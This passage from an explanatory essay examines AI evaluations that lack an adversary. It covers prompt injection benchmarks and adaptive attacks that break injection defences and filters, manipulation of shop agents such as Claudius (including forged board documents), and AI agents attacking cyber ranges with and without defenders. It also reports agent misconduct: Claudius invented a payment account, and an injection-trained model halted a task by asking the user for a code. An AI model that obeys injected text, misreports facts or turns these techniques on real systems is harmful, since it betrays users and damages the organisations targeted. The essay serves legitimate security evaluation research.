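The attackers could query KataGo's network and play against an unchanging version of the program as often as they liked. A tournament opponent plays only a few games and can't see the program's calculations. One could object that almost any complex program would fail under the attackers' conditions, and that the result is weak evidence about real use.

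An attacker could realistically have this access to KataGo, because anyone can download the program and run it at home. The objection is stronger for programs that their owners keep private. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker on other programs without retraining it, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those results are remarkable for a novice-level player but far below the 97% it won against KataGo.

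People transferred the attack to new opponents much more successfully because they understood the idea and could adapt it. Attackers needed the access only to discover the weakness, so, as with altered images, someone could practise on a public program and then attack a private one.

The assumption that the program never changes is harder to defend. An operator who notices a string of strange losses can retrain the program or switch it off, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack. But KataGo's first retraining took months to work, which would have left an attacker plenty of time.

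Retraining also made the attack harder for people, but not impossible. Pelrine tried to copy two of the newer ring attacks against the December 2023 version of KataGo. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with one at 512 visits, and won on his third attempt with the other at 4,096 visits.

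## AI agents tested with honest web pages, tools and customers

Unlike a Go program, which reads only the board, an AI agent reads web pages, emails and files, many of them written by strangers. Anyone who writes text that an agent reads could influence what it does, but the best-known agent benchmarks don't include anyone who tries to manipulate the agent this way.

### How agent benchmarks score success

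WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, sets 812 tasks on working copies of common types of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. A program checks each result, for example by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one or by looking for the change the user asked for. The sites run on the tester's machines, so every agent finds the same pages and no outsider can edit them.

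SWE-bench, from the same year, tests software repair with 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 Python projects. The agent receives the code and a report, and changes the code. The change must make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The people who wrote the reports wanted their problems fixed and had no reason to mislead an agent.

Tau-bench (2024) adds a customer, played by a second language model from a script. The agent works for a shop or an airline, with a database and a set of company rules, and succeeds if the database ends up as it should. In some scripts, the customer presses for a refund that the rules forbid. But the scripts are fixed in advance, and nobody tries one lie after another on a particular agent until something works.

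Tau-bench also measures reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Agents can therefore be quite unreliable even without an attacker, so a fair estimate of an attacker's effect has to subtract these ordinary failures.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that WebArena, SWE-bench and similar benchmarks assume that tools return trustworthy information. Testing under this assumption is a reasonable way to find out whether an agent can do a job at all, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody tampers with the information.

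### How prompt injection works

Suppose a user asks an assistant when the local library closes on Saturday. The library's web page gives the hours, but it also contains a sentence, in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to answer in rhyme. The assistant gives the closing time in a rhyming couplet. This is harmless, but the user didn't ask for it, and the assistant has taken an instruction from a page it was only supposed to read. If the assistant could also send email or make payments, a malicious person could have hidden an instruction to do one of those things instead.

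This is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade the agent to break its developer's rules.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way agents take in text. An ordinary program can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes all of it in the same way, so it can treat text from a page as a request from the user.

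An agent can't resist injections by ignoring every instruction it finds. If a user asks it to change a password, the website may email a code and require it on the next page, and the agent has to follow the page's instruction to enter it. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to resist injections sometimes stopped at this kind of step. One model got as far as the code and then asked the user for it, although the user had told it to finish the job alone.

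The weakness also exists outside laboratories. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an injection could extract data without any action by the user. The flaw proves that an attack on a product was possible, but it is little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### AgentDojo and its three measures

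In the hijacking tests described earlier, NIST's staff used AgentDojo, a public test suite that researchers at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel agency. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to send money to someone else. Programs inspect the outcome to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

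This produces three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share that it completes when an injection is present.
- Attack success rate here counts attacked tasks, not attempts.

Benign utility is an ordinary capability score. Utility under attack and attack success rate are both necessary because one can change without the other. An agent that gives up immediately has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. Another agent might pay the user's bill and then send money to the attacker, scoring full marks for utility under attack with an attack success rate of 100%.

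Dhouib and colleagues used all three measures to test a defence on Gemma 4, a small open model from Google. Without the defence, 39.5% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded, and the agent completed the user's task in 64.0% of the attacked cases. For the defence, they trained a copy of the model to respond to a text containing an injection just as the original responded to the same text without one. Attack success fell to 1.0%, and the agent completed the user's task in 80.5% of the attacked cases. Its completion rate without attacks fell by one percentage point. An earlier training method gave equal protection but lowered that rate by seven points.

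These attacks were static, so the 1.0% measures resistance only to a known collection of texts. Benign utility scores can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang, Li and colleagues note that in most existing tests the user's request already contains all the instructions the agent needs. A defence that discards all guidance from outside sources therefore loses few points on those tests, though it would make the agent less useful in real work.

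### The same agents with and without attacks

AgentDojo's tasks average about four steps. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 87 longer tasks, averaging nearly 16 steps, along with 28 simulated working environments and 512 tools. Another program looked for places where an attacker could leave text that the agent would later read, such as a comment field. The attacks worded the malicious instruction in six ways. Checking programs then compared the environment's final state with two lists of conditions, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's.

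The table gives the results for two models and labels the six wordings as Mou and colleagues do. The "basic combined" attack is an older kind that earlier test suites used.

| Attack | GPT-4.1, user's task completed | GPT-4.1, attack succeeded | Gemini 3.1 Pro, user's task completed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Basic combined | 75.9% | 1.2% | 81.9% | 3.5% |
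| Important template | 74.7% | 70.6% | 80.7% | 23.1% |
| Multi-turn | 41.3% | 58.0% | 82.7% | 24.2% |
| Decision hijacking | 52.5% | 50.1% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| Reasoning criteria | 78.1% | 30.4% | 81.7% | 63.2% |
| Tool selection | 74.1% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 32.6% |

GPT-4.1 failed 21.4% of the time with no attacker present. The worst attack raised its failure rate by 37 percentage points, so ordinary error accounts for roughly a third of its failures under that attack and the attacker for the rest.

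No attack lowered Gemini's task completion by more than three points, yet one attack succeeded 63.2% of the time. In many cases the agent must have both finished the user's task and carried out the attacker's instruction. A benchmark that scored only the user's task would have shown almost no change during these attacks.

The older attack hardly worked on any of the leading models. A tester who used only that attack would have measured a 1.2% success rate against GPT-5, but the five newer wordings had success rates between 33% and 59%.

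Agents that were better at their tasks were not always safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the most user tasks under four of the six attacks, but four of the six also succeeded against it at least 73% of the time. Mou and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well, since Qwen3-4B, a weak model in their test, often failed to carry out the attacker's task. However, GPT-5 resisted most of the attacks better than the older GPT-4.1. They present the test as a stress test, not as an estimate of risk in real products, and all of its environments are synthetic.

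An attacker doesn't even need to give instructions. In Potemkin, the test that Zhan and colleagues built, the tools simply return false information. In one experiment, an agent judged whether a claim was true after retrieving ten passages about it. With honest passages, five models from 2024 gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time on average. When one passage in ten was false, the figure rose to 40.2%. With three false passages it was 55.8%, and with five it was 57.9%. (The figures under attack leave out cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.)

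This resembles Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, except that the false passages contradict the true ones. When half the evidence is false, a careful person with no other source might also be misled, but the result for a single false passage is much harder to excuse.

In a second experiment, agents followed references through a collection of 9,878 real scientific papers, to which the testers had added fake papers that cited each other in a circle. GPT-4o entered the trap in 94.6% of runs. Llama 3 did so in only 5.6%, but an agent can look secure because it is too weak to reach the trap. In 450 runs, Llama 3 looked up a paper and followed a reference only eight times, and in seven of those eight it entered the trap.

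Zhan and colleagues repeated both attacks on five newer models released by early 2026. With half the passages false, the average rate of wrong verdicts was 42.5%, down from 58.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3%, and GPT-5.2 had 39.1%. The newer models still entered the citation traps in 72.7% of runs on average, though the better ones got out sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 spent about 19% of their steps on fake papers, compared with 57% for Qwen 3.5. The newer models' results all come from attacked runs, so we can't tell from them exactly how much of the failure the attacker caused.

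### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr and colleagues, who broke the twelve defences described at the start, used AgentDojo to test several of them. Two of these change only the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of injections. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time when they were fixed and 96% when they were adaptive.

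The adaptive attacker was a program that used only known methods. It wrote an injection, ran the agent, scored the outcome and used the better attempts to write new injections.

Other defences use a separate model to screen out suspicious text before it reaches the agent. The attacks got past three of these filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many successful injections looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked honest messages.

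A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. In the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something in the material it read must have prompted them. The attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check and 95% of the time after learning how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. With images, programs had done better than people, because even simple ones found flaws that people would never have noticed.

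One fair objection to these figures is that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the filters, let them see how confident each filter was. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost a criminal. They still consider filters worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a defence can stop the standard attacks and still be broken by others, a possibility that the inventors of image defences had also missed.

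The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has since become much smaller for at least one model. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared four adaptive attackers on AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, AgentDojo's ready-made attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios, and the best adaptive attacker, given a fixed amount of computing, succeeded in 84.1%. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the ready-made attack succeeded in four of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in six, a difference that could easily be chance.

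Damianakis and Psounis told their attacker the user's task and the goal of the attack, which few real attackers would know so exactly. They also warn that other attackers might succeed more often. Even so, 6% is far below the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues recorded a year earlier. The difference shows that resistance to adaptive attacks can improve, though the two studies used different attackers and budgets.

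### A public competition

The largest test with human attackers ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their own rules. The agents worked in 44 simulated jobs and ran on 22 leading models, whose names the organisers hid. In one job, the attacker posed as an ordinary user and tried to get someone else's records from a medical assistant that was supposed to keep them private. Participants saw each result immediately and could try again. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

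In one month, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules, and some 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' main figure is 12.7%, because they divide the successes by the number of user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts. Every model broke its rules at least once for every type of behaviour that the organisers targeted, so by that measure the rate was 100%.

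Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The difference was largest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action (36.8% against 4.2%). Models had apparently learned to be wary of users before the text they read, which is a problem for agents because most of their work is reading.

The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks made models misbehave on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not taken part. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5, for instance, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability benchmarks, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

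These were the models of early 2025. The organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private and add new attacks from later competitions.

### Developers' figures from 2026

Developers now publish their own prompt injection results, and the best figures are far lower than those of 2025. The results are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own attacker, scenarios and number of attempts.

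In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, attacks on a restricted coding task failed in all 200 attempts, but attacks on an agent that operated a computer screen often succeeded. Digital Applied (2026) gives the June figure for coding with Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the July results for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The Google figure comes from a report on Gemini 4 that Damianakis and Psounis cite.

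| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | Breach with 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | Breach within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | Breach within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Share of attempts | 0.41% |
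| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Breach within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Share of attempts | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use | Breach within 150 attempts | 40% |

The published attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) and Claude Opus 5 (2.0%) don't show which model is safer, because the first is for one attempt and the second is for fifteen. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed about 44% of the time (1 − 0.9623^15). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The two companies also used different attackers, which makes the rates harder to compare.

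In October OpenAI reported newer figures for GPT-6 Sol. According to Cross, the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. Indirect attacks are still harder to stop, as they were in the 2025 competition. TechRepublic notes that the rates for GPT-5.6 describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

Attack success rates have fallen within single tests. In Gray Swan's test, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. In coding, the share of successful attempts fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, although it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. It also doesn't carry over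 to other settings, since attacks in the July coding test described earlier breached 13 of 40 scenarios on the same model.

Adaptive tests can understate how vulnerable a model is. In Google's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker free to use any method breached 40% of the scenarios in 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to one family of techniques, it breached 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same techniques, so it must have missed attacks that were available to it.

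### A simulated shop and real ones

Researchers deliberately wrote most of the attacks so far. Customers can also cause an agent to make mistakes, as Anthropic found when it moved a shopkeeping test from a simulation to an office.

Vending-Bench is a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. It was released in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is the value of its cash and goods at the end. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy, based on factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. Customers may not buy a drink if it's too expensive, but they can't ask for a discount.

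In Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business, the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely between runs, and every model failed badly in some of them. In one run, the agent decided that it had closed the business and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures came from ordinary errors that accumulated over a very long task, without anyone provoking the agent.

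In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began the first phase of Project Vend by putting an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and staff could message Claudius. In about a month, the value of the business fell from roughly $1,000 to less than $800.

According to Anthropic's account, Claudius made many of its mistakes without an adversary involved. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it did not act on the offer. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. At one point it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

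Claudius also lost money when its customers, who were staff, talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. It is debatable whether they count as adversaries, because people who ask for a discount usually want a bargain, not to harm the shop. Some were also plainly curious to see what the agent would put up with. Either way, the simulation had left out customers who negotiate with the shopkeeper.

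In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs, and added another agent as its manager. By December 2025 the business had largely stopped losing money. Claudius had improved most at ordinary tasks, but people could still persuade it to do foolish things. It was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until somebody pointed out that American law forbids trading in onion futures.

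The hardest trial, which Joanna Stern reported on in December 2025, took place in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Dozens of journalists could message the agent, and several tried to break it. One exchanged more than 140 messages with it to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then offered its goods for free. Another claimed that charging for goods broke a company rule. The journalists also persuaded the agent to buy a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which it gave away. After Andon Labs installed a newer version with a manager agent, a reporter produced forged board documents that appeared to suspend the manager's authority. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

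Adversaries in the strict sense caused most of that loss. The journalists could see how the agent responded, change their story and try again, much as the automated attackers did on AgentDojo. They risked nothing by doing so, whereas an ordinary shop could ban a customer who forged its board papers, or call the police. The newsroom was therefore a harsher setting than most shops face. There was also no matching shop with honest customers, and the models, staff and stock differed from those in Anthropic's office. The trial shows that determined people could push a deployed agent into losses, but it doesn't provide a figure comparable to AgentDojo's three measures.

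In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which adds suppliers who overcharge or promise one thing and deliver another, and customers who demand refunds. An agent that believes everyone will now lose money in the simulation too. But every model takes the same standard test, and none of these characters will send 140 messages to find out what a particular agent can be made to believe.

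## AI hacking tests on networks without defenders

Developers and governments also test how well AI agents can break into computer networks, because a capable agent could help criminals or hostile states. The agent is the attacker in these tests, so the missing adversary is the defender. Usually nobody watches the network, blocks the agent's connection or changes a stolen password. This may make AI systems look more dangerous than they are, whereas leaving out the adversary in the earlier cases made them look more reliable than they were.

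The difference between weakly protected systems and hardened ones, which their owners have configured to resist attack, affects how companies classify their models. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A model could do very well on a weakly protected network without coming close to that level.

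### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, in a computer system with a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to reach the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right text or doesn't.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels, from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that usually require ten years of professional experience. No model could solve the hardest tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

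These tasks each test a narrow skill on a target that doesn't defend itself. Some human contests include a live opponent. Anthropic mentions the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams defend networks while other people attack them. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tested AI models both with and without an opponent. Leading models scored about 70% on questions about security but only 20% to 40% in contests that combined attack and defence. That drop can't be attributed to the opponent alone, because the contests also required many steps and the questions did not.

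A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to practise or test attack and defence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out breaking in. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

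### Results on the two ranges

AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The table combines the April results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

| Model | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Cooling Tower, attempts completed |
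|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 steps out of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10; average of 22 steps | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The newer checkpoint's three successes on Cooling Tower are harder to attribute to chance, because no model had completed that range before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

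In July, AISI reported on two models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a full attempt with it cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

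AISI said that the ranges had no active defenders, none of the defensive tools that companies often use, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The ranges still lacked all three when AISI tested the open models in July.

The lack of a penalty for alarms could make a large difference. Suppose that every one of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then removes the intruder. If these chances are independent, the intruder gets through all 32 steps unnoticed with probability

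0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

A model that completes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would then complete about 12%. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts, except that here the defender is the one who needs to succeed only once. The 5% figure is made up, and an attacker who expected a defender would probably work more quietly. But the undefended range doesn't penalize noise, so a model has no reason to work quietly there, and its results can't show how well it would do so against a defender.

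The DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999 had the opposite fault, because they tested detectors against recorded attackers who could not respond. AISI's staff knew about the missing defenders well before the Mythos results. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests, and describes plans for more realistic ranges with defensive tools. However, a range that responds to intruders is harder to build, and its results are harder to compare.

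### Zero Energy

In April AISI promised ranges with active monitoring, real-time response to intrusions, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. By December it had delivered part of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduces a range with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it.

Zero Energy represents the network of a company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate office, management and research sections, and staff with special privileges must use a dedicated workstation. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no account on the network. AISI tells it only to gain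 administrative control of the research section.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

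This answers one objection to the earlier results, that the models could only follow a series of weaknesses the designers had planted. The objection about defenders still applies, because Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.

Other features of the test made the attack easier. A mistake in the router's settings let the model pose as a machine inside the network, so it could skip the outer computers it was supposed to break into first. AISI had turned off one of Windows's security features because it did not work well in the simulation. It had also switched off the models' own safeguards, which makes the result a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with them. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

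A test by the security company Irregular suggests how much the missing security team might matter. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score hardly changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Zero Energy mainly tests breaking in, the skill that improved. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two testers used different targets and "hardened" covers a wide range of protection.

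The National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation.

### The same attacker with and without a defender

The best way to find out how much a defender matters is to run the same attacker on the same network with and without one. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did this in April 2026 in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Their attacker was a set of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents started with one machine of their own and had to discover the network's layout.

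The defenders were AI agents too. They had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools. They could change passwords, stop suspicious programs, block connections and cut off machines that the attacker had taken over. Some used the same Claude model as the attacker, and others used alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

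The table shows the main results. For the networks of six and 30 machines, the defended results are for defenders that covered every machine.

| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Larger network, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken over | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
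| Military exercise | 16 machines taken over | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

(The undefended attacker in the military exercise found a machine beyond the original 15.)

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the results on the small and larger networks as a fall from 100% to 0%. On the larger network, however, the attacker captured only 20 of 30 flags when there was no defender, so the fall was from 67%. The effect is still very large, and one defender with control of all 30 machines cost only $1.31 to run.

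Partial defense helped much less. With a defender on only one of the 30 machines, the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags, because nine other web servers had the same weakness as the first. One of these defenders also set up its firewall in the wrong order and locked itself out.

Complete cover worked on the larger network because the defenders set every machine to refuse incoming connections by default, making all the servers unreachable. This stops intruders but would probably stop customers too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted flags and captured machines but did not score the defenders on whether ordinary users could still work. A fair test of a defender also needs a measure like AgentDojo's benign utility.

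The enterprise exercise was a harder test of the defenders. Claude changed all the passwords on the company's main Windows network and blocked thousands of attempts to guess a login. But it didn't change the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands Claude used to change the others. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, found an administrator's new password in the records and took control of the network. The attack took 12 hours 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours 11 minutes when nobody defended the network.

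The attacker took over 6 machines against this defender instead of 11, a drop of 45%. The 11 comes from the attacker's better of two undefended runs. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker also took over only 6 machines. With only one defended run, it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the defender. The longer time is better evidence that Claude hindered the attacker, although it also rests on one run.

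The weaker defender, alias2-mini, made no difference to the number of machines lost. It noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, whereas Claude had taken about two hours, and it removed some malware that had been on the network from the start. But it left the old passwords in place, and after four hours it changed the login settings on its own machine and permanently locked itself out. The result of a test can depend heavily on how good the defender is, so adding one is not enough to make the test realistic.

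In the military exercise, Claude detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get round the block and failed. The attacker also failed when alias2-mini was defending, but mainly because of strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which the exercise had included from the beginning. This defender put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network.

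The fall from 16 machines to zero also overstates the defenders' effect, because the undefended attacker had more time. It had about 48 hours over several sessions, while one defended run lasted less than seven hours and the other less than five. In an undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took over three machines, so a comparison over similar times is closer to three against zero.

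Other choices favoured the defenders, who had a 30-minute head start in both commercial exercises. The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords noisily enough to be easily noticed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the noise probably made detection look better than it would be against a quieter attacker, and that results this variable need more runs.

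They also had commercial interests in the outcome. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which shares its name with alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the enterprise and military exercises. They conclude that small models can defend competently against leading ones, but most of the evidence comes from the two simpler networks, where blocking all connections was enough.

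Even with these faults, the experiment shows that a defender can greatly reduce what a given attacker achieves. It doesn't establish how much a defender would lower AISI's scores, because the results varied too much between networks. With a defender present, the attacker went from complete success to complete failure on one network but still won on another. The attacker was also weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

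Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues hope that such ranges will remain difficult as AI improves, because better models can defend as well as attack. But stronger defenders would also make the scores harder to interpret. An attacker that succeeds half the time against each year's best defender may be getting far more dangerous to organisations still using last year's defences. To measure that, testers would have to keep some of the older defenders.

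### Why the tests may also understate capability

These tests differ from real attacks in other ways besides leaving out the defender, and some of those differences make models look weaker than they are.

AISI limits how much a model may read and write in each attempt. On the short tasks it uses to track progress, the limit is 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't measure the difference between them. The limit on the ranges is 40 times higher, but the models were still making progress when they reached it. AISI expects that they would have gone further with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

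AISI also uses fairly simple software to connect the models to their tools, and the models work without human help. Better software or an experienced hacker could get a model past where it got stuck. AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker, which may be the more common way for criminals to use them.

Repeated attempts help the attacker here too. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten, but an attacker who could keep trying would probably need only a few. On an undefended network, the attacker loses only computing time when an attempt fails. A good defender would learn from the first failure and fix the weakness, so leaving out the defender affects both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the value of trying again.

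These biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. More tokens help most when a model is making slow progress on a hard problem, but they don't help once a defender has disconnected it. AISI's results are good evidence of what a model can do on a network where nobody responds, but applying them to other networks requires knowing how often defenders respond.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some live systems do have such gaps. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sometimes sends its own team to attack an organisation's network, with the organisation's permission. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how a CISA team used the same methods on two operators of critical infrastructure at the same time. At one, the security staff spotted the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within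 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, because the real alarms were hidden among thousands of false ones. McHugh had warned of this problem when he criticised the DARPA tests.

The CISA team gained control of the main Windows network at both organisations, even the one that responded quickly. The attackers were people, so the exercise isn't direct evidence about AI. But it shows that a range without an active defender is a fair model of some important networks, and that a prompt response doesn't always keep a skilled intruder out.

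In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal data and some passwords and keys. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models.

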